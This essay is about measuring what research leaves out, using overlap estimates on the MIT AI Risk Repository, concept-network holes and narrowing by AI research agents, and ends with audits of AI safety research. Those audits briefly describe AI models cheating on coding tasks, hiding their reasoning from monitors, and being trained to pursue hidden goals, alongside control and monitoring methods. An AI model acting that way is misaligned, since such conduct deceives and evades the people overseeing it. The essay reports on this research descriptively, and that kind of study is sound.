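Slattery and colleagues publish a table showing which documents mention which subdomains, so anyone can apply the Chao formula to it. A part of the table is the best place to start, because the full table then provides an answer to compare with. The nine documents added in December 2025 mention 23 subdomains between them. Five of these appear in only one of the nine documents and four appear in exactly two. The estimated number of missing subdomains is

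(8 / 9) × 5² / (2 × 4) = 2.8

which makes a total of about 26. The full table has 24, and the only one missing from the nine documents is the welfare of AI systems. So the Chao estimate was slightly too high, but nine documents were enough to show that few subdomains remained. The Good-Turing estimate was too pessimistic. The nine documents contain 71 mentions of subdomains, five of them unique, so the chance of a new one on the next mention would be 5 / 71, or 7%. In the full table, AI welfare accounts for only two of about 600 mentions.

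| Documents | Subdomains found | In one document only | In exactly two | Chao estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 added in December 2025 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 26 |
| The 54 usable ones by December 2024 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| All 72 usable ones by December 2025 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Because f₂ is zero in the second row, the formula there uses f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) in place of f₁² / (2f₂). The resulting estimate is zero missing subdomains. The estimate in the last row is also zero, since every subdomain appears in at least two documents. Taken literally, this would mean that the 24 subdomains cover every kind of risk.

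### The subdomain that arrived late

The second row was wrong within a year. The scheme still had 23 subdomains in December 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), which listed adding or removing categories as a stretch goal for 2025. A year later it had 24, according to the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The new subdomain was multi-agent risks, which the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as risks from the way AI systems interact, such as systems colluding or one system's failure causing others to fail.

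The likely prompt was a 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the repository's description of the subdomain draws on heavily. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes these risks from those of single agents or less advanced systems, which most research and policy discussions focus on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Slattery and colleagues add that agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and that the risks could grow as AI systems become more numerous and autonomous.

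The Good-Turing estimate would have given almost no warning. By December 2024 the repository had about 440 mentions of subdomains, and only one subdomain had been mentioned exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next mention would need a new subdomain was about 0.2%. The 18 documents added in 2025 contain 168 mentions, and five of these, or 3%, concern multi-agent risks, a new subdomain. The method assumes that the next documents will resemble the earlier ones, but researchers had turned their attention to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues would expect this kind of change in any list of alignment questions.

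None of the 56 documents in the repository at the end of 2024 is coded as mentioning multi-agent risks. The documents may not mention the subject, or the coders may have filed some mentions under other headings and never gone back to them. In the second case, the estimate failed because of how the coders sorted the risks.

The rules for admitting documents may also have delayed the discovery. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, and during the project they decided to exclude documents that deal with only one category of risk. The multi-agent report covers one subdomain of the 24, so a strict reading of the rule would have excluded it. New subjects often appear first in specialised work, so a repository that admits only broad surveys will tend to miss them until those surveys cover them.

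### How broad a category is

The number of subdomains was partly the designers' choice. Slattery and colleagues started from a classification by Weidinger and colleagues (2022), which had 20 categories of risk. They coded 100 risks against it, changed the categories because some risks didn't fit, and then did the same with another 100. The number of categories went from 20 to 24, then to 22, then to 23 for the first release, and to 24 again when they added the multi-agent category. One draft had a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons, which they later merged into a broader one.

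Merging categories removes the rare entries that the estimates depend on. Coghlan and Parker (2023), a document in the repository, is entirely about how AI could harm animals. The table records it under environmental harm, a subdomain defined by the energy use of data centres and the materials in their hardware. If harm to animals had its own column and no other document mentioned it, the table's final row would have one subdomain that appears only once. The Chao formula would then give about half a missing subdomain instead of none.

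At the other extreme, an analyst could treat each of the 1,725 extracted risks as a separate question. Many would appear only once because of their wording, so the estimated number missing would be very large. A result of "nothing missing" therefore applies only to categories of a particular breadth. One could reasonably conclude that the 24 subdomains cover the broad subjects in published classifications, but not that these classifications contain every specific risk. The reliability of the subdomain assignments is also unclear, since one person coded each risk and nobody has tested whether outsiders would agree. A single coding mistake can matter when an estimate rests on one or two rare entries.

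### When the list-makers think alike

Two groups who have read the same papers will think of many of the same questions. Suppose there really are 60 questions, and the groups write lists of 40 and 30 as before, but now share 28 entries instead of 20. The estimate is

40 × 30 / 28 = 43

Together the groups have found 42 questions and missed 18, but the formula estimates that they missed only one. The overlap rose because the groups think alike, but under the formula a larger overlap implies that few questions remain. Someone with only the two lists couldn't tell which explanation is correct.

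The repository contains a real example from Weidinger and colleagues, whose 2022 classification covers 13 subdomains and whose 2023 classification covers the same 13 and two more. The formula gives 13 × 15 / 13 = 15, so the two lists, by overlapping teams, appear complete even though they cover only 15 of 24 subdomains. The table below compares this result with those from pairing the 2022 list with lists by three other teams, led by Wirtz, Hendrycks and Saghiri.

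| Second list, paired with Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Subdomains in second list | Shared | Estimated total | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Wirtz and colleagues (2022) | 14 | 8 | 23 | 19 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | 6 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| Saghiri and colleagues (2022) | 10 | 4 | 33 | 19 |

The second and third pairs give estimates close to the real total of 24, while the fourth gives one that is far too high. Saghiri and colleagues concentrate on technical failures, which Weidinger and colleagues largely leave out, so their lists overlap less than two general lists would. The method overestimates how much is missing when the lists come from specialists with different interests, and underestimates it when they come from people with the same background. The comparison is rough because Slattery and colleagues built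 their scheme by extending the 2022 list, and a different starting point might have produced different subdomains.

An analyst who wants a realistic estimate should therefore choose list-makers who have little in common. This is another reason to include patients, who are less likely than a second group of researchers to repeat the first group's omissions. Lists written by AI models are a doubtful substitute, because different models tend to produce similar ideas.

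With three or more lists, statisticians can measure some of the dependence between them and adjust for it. For instance, they can check whether the first two lists share more entries than either shares with the third. They still have to assume something about the questions missing from every list, and the data can't test that assumption.

Lists can also overlap too much even when their authors have never met, because some questions are obvious to everyone. Suppose 30 of the 60 questions are obvious, with a 90% chance of appearing on any list, and 30 are obscure, with a 10% chance. Two independent authors would each write about 30 questions and share about 25, so the estimated total would be 30 × 30 / 25, or 36. The two lists together would contain about 35 questions. Going by the estimate, they would miss about one question, but they would actually miss about 25, nearly all of them obscure.

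More lists solve this problem. With ten lists of the same kind, about 12 obscure questions would appear once and six would appear twice. The Chao formula would give 0.9 × 12² / (2 × 6), or about 11 missing questions, which is close to the true number of about ten. But if the lists' authors thought alike, ten lists might be little better than one.

### Questions that no list-maker could pose

In this example, every question has at least a 10% chance of appearing on a list. If question *i* has no chance, pᵢ is 0 and its term in f₀ is (1 − 0)ᵏ = 1 for any number of lists, so it is always missing. Its terms in f₁ and f₂ are both 0, so an estimate based only on f₁ and f₂ would be the same whether there were no such questions or a thousand.

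Suppose experts could think of 50 questions, each with a 50% chance of appearing on any given list. Ten lists would almost certainly contain all 50, nearly all of them several times, and the Chao estimate would be about 50. If there were another 100 questions that none of the experts could think of, the lists and the estimate would be the same. Coverage calculated from the estimate of 50 would then be three times too high, even if the experts were independent and the matching was perfect. The Chao estimate would still be correct as a minimum, but it would be far below the total.

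Whether a question has any chance of appearing depends on who writes the lists and when. In the lung disease example, adding a few long-term patients would give the question about memory a real chance, and the estimates could then begin to reflect it. Multi-agent risks are an in-between case, because some specialists were already studying them, but general classifications were unlikely to include them until AI agents became common.

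The repository's team seems aware of this. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the team warned that the repository might still lack some risks because of the researchers' bias, and because some risks are still emerging or belong to particular fields. Adding more documents does not remove the problem, because nearly all the documents come from people who already write about AI risks. Slattery and colleagues also limited their search to English and excluded classifications that concern a single industry, such as medicine. A risk known only to hospital staff or to people who write in another language would have little chance of entering the repository, and the overlap between the 74 documents cannot be used to estimate how many such risks there are.

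## Looking for gaps in the text itself, without a list

The papers in a field contain more than any one reader knows, so researchers can look for gaps in the papers themselves, without asking anyone to write a list. They can search for facts that nobody has connected, combinations of subjects that no study has tried, or signs that studies concentrate on a few topics.

### Two facts that nobody had put together

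In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow. *EpiphaNet*, which presents a later tool based on his idea, describes his reasoning. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Some papers on blood that did not mention Raynaud's reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson connected the two findings by going through the titles of both sets of papers by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*.

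DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) by giving 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. The support is modest because the trial was small and only some patients benefited, but the question was clearly worth asking.

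The general method is now called literature-based discovery. If some papers link A with B, others link B with C, and none links A with C, then a link between A and C is a candidate for study. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge that stays buried because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. Swanson found other such links, including one between magnesium and migraine.

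This method arguably found a question that no published paper had posed. But Swanson started from a disease that people already wanted to treat, and both of the facts he connected were in print. In the lung disease example, his method could have led the agency to the question about memory if lung specialists had reported that the standard drug lowers the level of a certain vitamin, and neurologists had reported that a low level harms memory. It could not have done so if nobody had measured either effect.

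The method is also much harder to use when the answer is unknown. Someone who already suspects a link between A and C only has to look for the Bs that connect them, which is called closed discovery. Open discovery starts with only A, so the searcher must follow every B to every C. If Raynaud's had 100 Bs and each of those had 100 Cs, there would be up to 10,000 chains to consider. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports an open search that ranked candidates by how many links they shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more elaborate ranking put both lower. Counting shared links favours subjects with many papers, and only a few reports had connected Raynaud's with the thickness of blood.

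Developers usually test these tools by giving them only papers published before a discovery and checking whether they recover it. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes such a test, which used sentences published before 1986 to look for connections between Raynaud's and fish oil. In the closed version of the test, the developers supplied both Raynaud's and fish oil, so the tool only had to find what connected them.

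A back-dated test can confirm only the gaps that somebody later filled. Of the 1,024 candidates that ranked above fish oil, most were probably useless, but a few may have been good ideas that nobody has ever pursued, and the test counts those as mistakes too. A tool's score therefore measures how well it predicts what researchers went on to do, which is different from finding what they neglected.

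### Holes in networks of concepts

The concepts in a large collection of papers form a network, with a link between any two that have appeared in the same paper. Suppose papers link the lung drug to a vitamin, the vitamin to memory, memory to old age, and old age back to the drug. If no paper links the drug to memory or the vitamin to old age, the loop surrounds a hole. Persistent homology, a technique from topology (the mathematics of shapes), can find such holes and record when each one appears and when new links fill it.

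Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, applied it to 34.4 million papers from 1900 to 2020. They treat three mutually linked concepts as a filled triangle, so a hole needs a loop of at least four. One of their examples starts in 1994, when Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Earlier papers had connected DNA computing to that problem indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman's direct link turned this chain into a loop. Just over two years later, another paper joined DNA computing to Boolean circuits and closed the gap.

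Only 0.84% of papers opened gaps, though this was twice the share found when the team shuffled the concept labels at random. Papers that opened gaps received 6.1% fewer citations in their first five years than papers that joined no new pair of concepts, but 31.4% more over twenty years. So a paper that opens a gap often starts something that others later find worthwhile. But Adleman had already asked his question by the time the gap appeared in the network, so in this case the method recorded a question that somebody had just posed.

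In *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, Luo and Evans (2026) measured how many holes researchers fill. They placed the concepts of 19 disciplines in a space where concepts that often appear in the same papers lie close together. They then imagined a ball growing around each concept, with a link forming whenever two balls touch. As the balls grow, loops and hollow cavities appear among the links and later close. These are the holes, and the size of the balls when a hole closes measures how large it was. A hole counts as filled if a single paper combines the concepts whose balls close it when they meet.

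| Kind of hole | Concepts one paper must combine to fill it | Share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two concepts | 2 | 73.5% |
| Loop | 3 | 8.1% |
| Cavity | 4 | 0.2% |

They could not compute cavities for six large disciplines, including medicine and physics, so the last row is based only on the others. An earlier study of mathematics, *Co-occurrence simplicial complexes in mathematics* (2018), fits the general picture. Most of the holes it found were still open when its data ended in 2007, and new ones kept forming.

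The 99.8% of cavities that remain open are a poor measure of neglect, for the same reason that the empty cells of the migration map were. Suppose we replace the vitamin and memory in the lung example with packaging and printing. Papers might link the drug to its packaging, packaging to printing, printing to old age (because older people struggle with small type) and old age to the drug. This loop has the same shape as the first, but a study of the drug's effect on printing would be pointless. Telling the two loops apart requires knowing what the words mean.

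Luo and Evans think some of the open holes are valuable. For example, four genes might make a cancer spread only when all four are active. Experiments on two or three of them would find nothing, so nobody would have a reason to test all four. Luo and Evans suggest that AI systems, which can consider many distant subjects at once, could search for such combinations. That's plausible, but in the network these four genes would stand out no more than any other four concepts that surround a cavity.

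Their evidence that holes are worth filling comes from citations. In the natural and empirical sciences, papers that joined two separate concepts were about 1.5 times as likely as other papers to be among the most-cited fifth, and papers that filled a cavity were 2.6 times as likely. In formal and design-oriented fields such as mathematics and economics, the corresponding figures were 1.2 and 0.9. However, researchers presumably choose the promising holes to fill, so these numbers are weak evidence about the holes they left alone. Luo and Evans also found that the concepts around holes that were later filled had been drifting apart more slowly than those around other holes, even before the holes were filled, so researchers may mostly fill holes that their field was already approaching.

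These methods don't need a list of questions, but someone or something has to supply the concepts. Luo and Evans drop concepts with fewer than ten papers because they can't place them reliably. This removes very few concepts, but some of them are bound to be new. A subject like multi-agent risks could be missing from such a network while the subject is new, just as it was missing from the AI Risk Repository. The network could contain the drug and memory as separate concepts, but not the drug's effect on memory, so a person would have to look at the hole and think of the question.

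### Asking a language model for the gap

A language model can read the papers and put the question into words in two ways. It can extract the gaps that authors mention in their own papers, often near the end. This helps build a reference list, but it finds only gaps that an author has already noticed. The model can also read a group of papers and propose its own questions.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ran the largest of the tests described here. They compared a single request to a language model with four more elaborate systems. AI Scientist criticises and revises its own idea over several rounds and can search for more papers. ResearchAgent first identifies a problem, then develops a method and an experiment, and scores the results at each stage. In Agent Laboratory, one copy of the model plays a postdoctoral researcher, another plays a doctoral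 student, and the two discuss a plan. Co-Scientist generates competing hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. The instructions in every case asked for something new, and Agent Laboratory's asked for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Across 155 research areas and five language models, Tang and Yang collected 219,655 usable ideas. They used a language model to separate each idea's question from its proposed method. Of these ideas, 90.4% contained a method absent from their five starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new question. In one case, the five papers were about how neural networks can take account of distant connections in a graph, and each of the five set-ups produced another technique for doing that.

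Even 10.5% probably overstates how many questions were new, because Tang and Yang compared each idea only with its five starting papers. A question missing from those papers might still have been familiar to everyone in the field. The labels are also uncertain, since the three language models that independently judged whether each idea's question was new all agreed 74% of the time.

None of this measures accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of proposed gaps that are real and matter. Calculating that share requires an answer key, which a tester could compile from gaps that experts have listed or from questions that researchers later studied. But if a system given papers about the lung drug proposed studying whether the drug harms memory, the tester would mark the proposal wrong under either key, because no expert had listed the question and no one had studied it. The system would lose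 points for the kind of proposal an auditor most wants.

Developers often rely on judgement instead. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto that involved more than 100 language researchers. The study found that people could rate ideas from language models as novel, but that the ideas were weaker on feasibility and limited in variety. Human judges can at least recognise a question they had never considered. But they see one proposal at a time, so they may not notice that a system keeps making the same few proposals.

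### Measuring breadth

To notice such repetition, researchers measure how widely a whole set of texts is spread. They first use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The usual measure of breadth is then the average distance between all pairs of texts:

Breadth = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

where n is the number of texts, eᵢ is the embedding of text *i* scaled to length 1, and the sum covers each pair once. The product eᵢ · eⱼ is the cosine similarity of two texts. It equals 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

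Unlike a score for soundness, this measure can distinguish the two health agencies from the first example, and calculating it doesn't require a list of questions. Suppose that two studies of the same question are 0.1 apart and two studies of different questions are 0.6 apart. The first agency, with 60, 30 and 10 studies on its three drug questions, has a breadth of 0.37. The second, with ten studies on each of ten questions, has a breadth of 0.55.

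Suppose a third agency pays for 50 studies of the lung drug and 50 studies of distant stars, two subjects that are 1.0 apart. Its breadth is also 0.55, yet it has studied only one question about the disease and left out damp housing, early detection and everything else. Breadth measures how far apart the studies are, and irrelevant work increases it. It doesn't identify the missing questions, so someone who learns that a portfolio is narrow still has to find out what to add.

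### Narrowing when scientists use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a different measure to compare research done with and without AI. They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences had used AI methods. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, and scored 0.875 out of 1 when checked against the judgement of human experts.

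In each field, the team drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, found the centre of each group's embeddings, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper *i* and c is the centre. They call this the knowledge extent, and they repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. The AI group was narrower in all six sciences, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

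Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the volume of topics studied by 4.63%. That wording is easy to misread, because the figure compares two groups of papers rather than counting topics or measuring change over time. The extent also depends entirely on the farthest paper in each sample, so one unusual study could raise it even if the other 999 moved closer together. A second measure, of how evenly the papers are spread, was also lower for AI research, which makes the finding more credible.

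The cause is less certain. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data helped explain why AI is used more in some subjects than others, while funding priorities and a subject's earlier impact made almost no difference. Geneticists similarly stayed with the genes that were easy to study. The team acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of the people who choose to use it. For most of the study period, 1980 to 2025, "using AI" meant running a tool such as an image classifier on a question that a scientist had chosen. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that choose the questions themselves.

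### Narrowing when AI systems propose the ideas

Tang and Yang studied ideas from such agents. They measured breadth as the average pairwise distance within each research area, and compared the AI ideas with the human papers used as starting points. For the other measures below, they compared the AI ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
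|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less broad than the human papers, and this held in all 12 fields except mathematics. The average distance was 0.570 between ideas from different models and 0.572 between ideas from different agent systems, so combining systems closed only about a third of the gap with human papers. Lists of open questions from different AI models are therefore a poor basis for the overlap formula.

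The second row is weaker evidence. Authors cite papers for many reasons, including for a statistical method or a passing comparison, so some later human papers were bound to be far from the starting papers without being more adventurous. The last row is weaker still. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 human papers closest to it. When they tested this method on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' real scores. An idea in an empty part of the field has no close neighbours, so its score would come from papers on other subjects.

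For the third row, Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords from human papers published in the same field a year later and calculated the share that the AI ideas had covered. This is the coverage formula with the following year's most popular subjects as the reference list, so, like a back-dated test, it gives a low score to an agent that proposes important questions everyone else ignored. The gap between 28.5% and 36.5% is good evidence that these agents are worse than people at anticipating where a field will go, but it is no evidence either way about whether they find neglected questions.

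Four of the five models tested were small, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was much more capable, but because of cost Tang and Yang used it for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its ideas had the lowest breadth of all, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, although its citation score was about equal to the human one. The stronger model did not produce a wider range of ideas in this sample, but one model tested on one year's papers is too little to show how newer systems would do.

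### Systems built for variety

Developers can also aim for variety directly. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write research proposals from only the titles of US National Science Foundation grants. The agent can search for papers, simulate a debate with experts from other fields, or take a "spark" step, in which it identifies an assumption behind the research, reverses it and builds a proposal on the result. The spark step resembles the method that Alvesson and Sandberg recommended to management scholars. The training rewarded proposals that were feasible, relevant and far from earlier work.

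The trained agent covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions than the model it started from. The improvement is substantial, but the starting model was small, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the figure doesn't compare the agent with human researchers. Another language model judged the proposals during training. If that model rated odd proposals as original, the agent would have learned to write odd proposals.

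Xu and colleagues worked on the variety of a whole community's research. They took 95 AI researchers, had a language model suggest several directions to suit each one, and then chose one direction per person. At each step they picked the direction with the highest value of

A − λρ

where A is how well the direction fits the researcher, ρ is its similarity to the closest direction already chosen, and λ sets how heavily to penalise repetition. Compared with simply asking a model for one idea per person, this reduced the average similarity between directions from 0.331 to 0.294. The similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.704 to 0.608. Some of the improvement came from giving the model more detailed profiles of the researchers, since the nearest-neighbour figure was already 0.663 without the penalty. Variety cost almost nothing in fit, which stayed at 99.9% of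 its earlier level, although a language model did the scoring.

The penalty only affects the choice among directions the model has already suggested. If the model suggests nothing about a question for any of the 95 researchers, no value of λ will add it. The method is good at stopping a community from doing the same thing many times, which is a real problem. In a small pilot study, 4 of 24 researchers received suggestions that nearly duplicated someone else's.

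*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. This counts against the idea that AI agents always converge on one approach. But the researchers supplied the question, so the agents could vary only in how they answered it. That fits Tang and Yang's finding that these systems come up with new methods much more easily than new questions.

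## Coverage measurements of AI safety research so far

Because measures of breadth don't show what to add, several teams have gone back to lists of categories to find what AI safety research leaves out. (AI safety is broader than alignment and includes, for example, work on preventing the misuse of AI systems.) Much like the makers of evidence gap maps, these teams sorted research papers, test questions or government documents into categories and looked for those with little or nothing in them.

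### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They aimed to help governments and charities avoid paying for work the companies would do anyway.

They read seven earlier research agendas and surveys, consulted experts, and settled on 11 approaches to making AI safe. To find papers, they went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for those with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to the one approach that fitted best, using a language model as a check. They also judged whether companies would have more reason to pursue each approach in the next few years.

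| Approach | Papers | Expected company research |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the human feedback used to train models | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations (testing models for dangerous properties) | 9 | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
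| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that might be easier to prove safe) | 2 | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms (simple models deliberately trained to misbehave, so that researchers can study them) | 1 | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Stays low |
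| Control (preventing harm even if a model works against its developers) | 0 | Some increase |

Four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The companies cover nine of the 11 approaches (82%) if one paper counts as coverage, but four (36%) if five are required.

The last column of the table is based on three incentives: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Better use of human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, so a company has reason to research it even if it cares little about safety. Model organisms offer no such benefit, and a company that has shown how its own models can become deceptive may be easier to sue for negligence. This analysis partly makes up for the count's biggest weakness, which is that it includes only published papers. Companies may keep research on robustness secret, for example, because publishing it could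 help attackers.

With only 80 papers, a few missing or misclassified ones can change the results. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because a bug in their code had left out relevant papers. Their search rules also excluded "Melting Pot", DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, partly because its title contains none of their search terms. The count of zero for multi-agent safety therefore doesn't mean that the companies had published nothing relevant.

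The zero for control has a different explanation. The paper that introduced the approach under that name came out in December 2023, seven months before the count ended, so the companies had little time to publish on it. Delaney and colleagues knew of no other paper that presented itself as control research. One of the methods in the December 2023 paper uses a weaker, trusted model to check the work of a stronger one, which is technically similar to older research that would fall under human feedback in the audit.

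Some of the gaps have narrowed since. In March 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which a weaker model read a stronger model's written reasoning and flagged cheating on coding tasks. This closely resembles the control method just described. In the same month Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, a clear example of a model organism, and asked other teams to discover the goal. Two papers can't show that a gap has closed, but neither approach is now as neglected as it looked.

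Safety by design was less neglected than the count suggests, because work on it was going on elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues note that a British government agency had committed £59 million to one version of this approach. The gap in multi-agent safety seems to have lasted longer. A later audit of five companies found little research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025.

### Research on AI systems in use

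That later audit is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left out research on systems that people already use. Strauss and colleagues included it because they thought many harms appear only once systems are in use.

One study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at six American universities or five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" roughly halved the collection, and a language model then reduced it to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

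The companies' papers were mostly about alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues then searched the whole collection for words linked to high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output). Only six company papers dealt with behavioural matters such as persuasion and flattery, and none examined whether chatbots can be addictive or how people form relationships with them.

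The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are unrelated to safety. The 67 papers equal about a quarter of the companies' safety output, which was the equivalent of 255 papers, but this comparison is rough because some of the 67 are not safety papers. For example, only 18% of the finance papers in the collection counted as safety research, compared with 94% of the copyright papers.

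The labels also partly determine the conclusion. Strauss and colleagues named one category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every paper in it counts as work done before release. That category includes some papers on flattery and persuasion, although the definition of another category, on risks after release, mentions both. The researchers also asked two language models what share of the papers on testing dealt substantially with systems in use. The answers ranged from 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified, and the share was about the same for companies and universities. The researchers do not report comparing any of the labels with human judgement.

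The collection is also incomplete. It lacks the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in the collection together had fewer than 18,000. The omission hardly affects the number of papers in each category, but it matters a great deal when Strauss and colleagues rank institutions by citations.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on AI in use to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with far-off catastrophes. But universities have no products to protect, and the share of their papers on high-stakes subjects was only two percentage points higher than companies'. Another of their explanations fits both groups better. Companies have records of how people use their systems but have reasons not to publish what they reveal, while outside researchers can't get the records.

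The most useful idea in the audit may be Strauss and colleagues' suggestion that lawsuits can show which harms deserve study. At the time, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and the collection held the equivalent of five papers on the subject. Plaintiffs don't choose their complaints to match researchers' interests, so lawsuits are a more independent sign of importance than most. But people sue only after a harm has occurred, and only if they can identify whom to sue.

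### Research agendas and the problems they address

The yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* counts research agendas instead of papers. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda spans several papers and organisations that have similar methods or aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. The 2025 edition has about 70 agendas, ranging from Anthropic's closely coordinated research on the circuits inside models to "iterative alignment", a very large body of work with no leader.

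The editors collected more than 3,000 links to papers and online posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025. They included everything by about 120 safety researchers, papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "AI alignment", and posts from two websites where people in the field discuss their work. A language model filtered the links and assigned them to research agendas, but it systematically missed relevant work, so the editors rechecked the filtered links by hand. Ten friends in the field then reviewed the draft, and the editors asked 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best.

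The review contains about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024. The editors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would raise the count only to about 360, so most of the increase probably comes from the editors searching harder. Comparing the two editions would therefore mostly measure the editors' effort rather than whether the field was covering more ground.

For each agenda, the editors add their best guess about which problems it would help with if it succeeded. They take the problems from a list by David Dalrymple (known online as Davidad), who runs the British programme on safety by design mentioned above. One problem on the list is that a highly capable system could fool the people who supervise it. Someone could use these guesses to turn the review into a kind of evidence gap map, with agendas down the side and problems across the top.

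The editors don't give the total number of agendas per problem in their account of their method, and such totals would be easy to misread. Iterative alignment would count once, the same as an agenda pursued by two people. A problem could have a total of ten even if all ten agendas were failing, because the editors record what an agenda would achieve if it worked. The totals would show which problems people are working on, but not whether the research on them is adequate.

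New agendas never start out empty, like rows added to a map during coding. The 2025 edition, for example, gained sections on multi-agent work and on written specifications of how models should behave. Agendas can become empty later, and the editors list those without public output that year separately and move inactive ones to a "Graveyard". These entries show which subjects researchers have abandoned, but not which ones they never took up. The editors also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about.

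### Test questions and the European code of practice

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) audited tests of AI models rather than research papers. European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe, large-scale risks, and a code of practice sets out how. The study sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into 22 categories taken from the code. Thirteen of the categories are capabilities, or things a model can do, and nine are propensities, or things it tends to do.

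To check the sorting, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Prandi and colleagues compared their labels with those of three language models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

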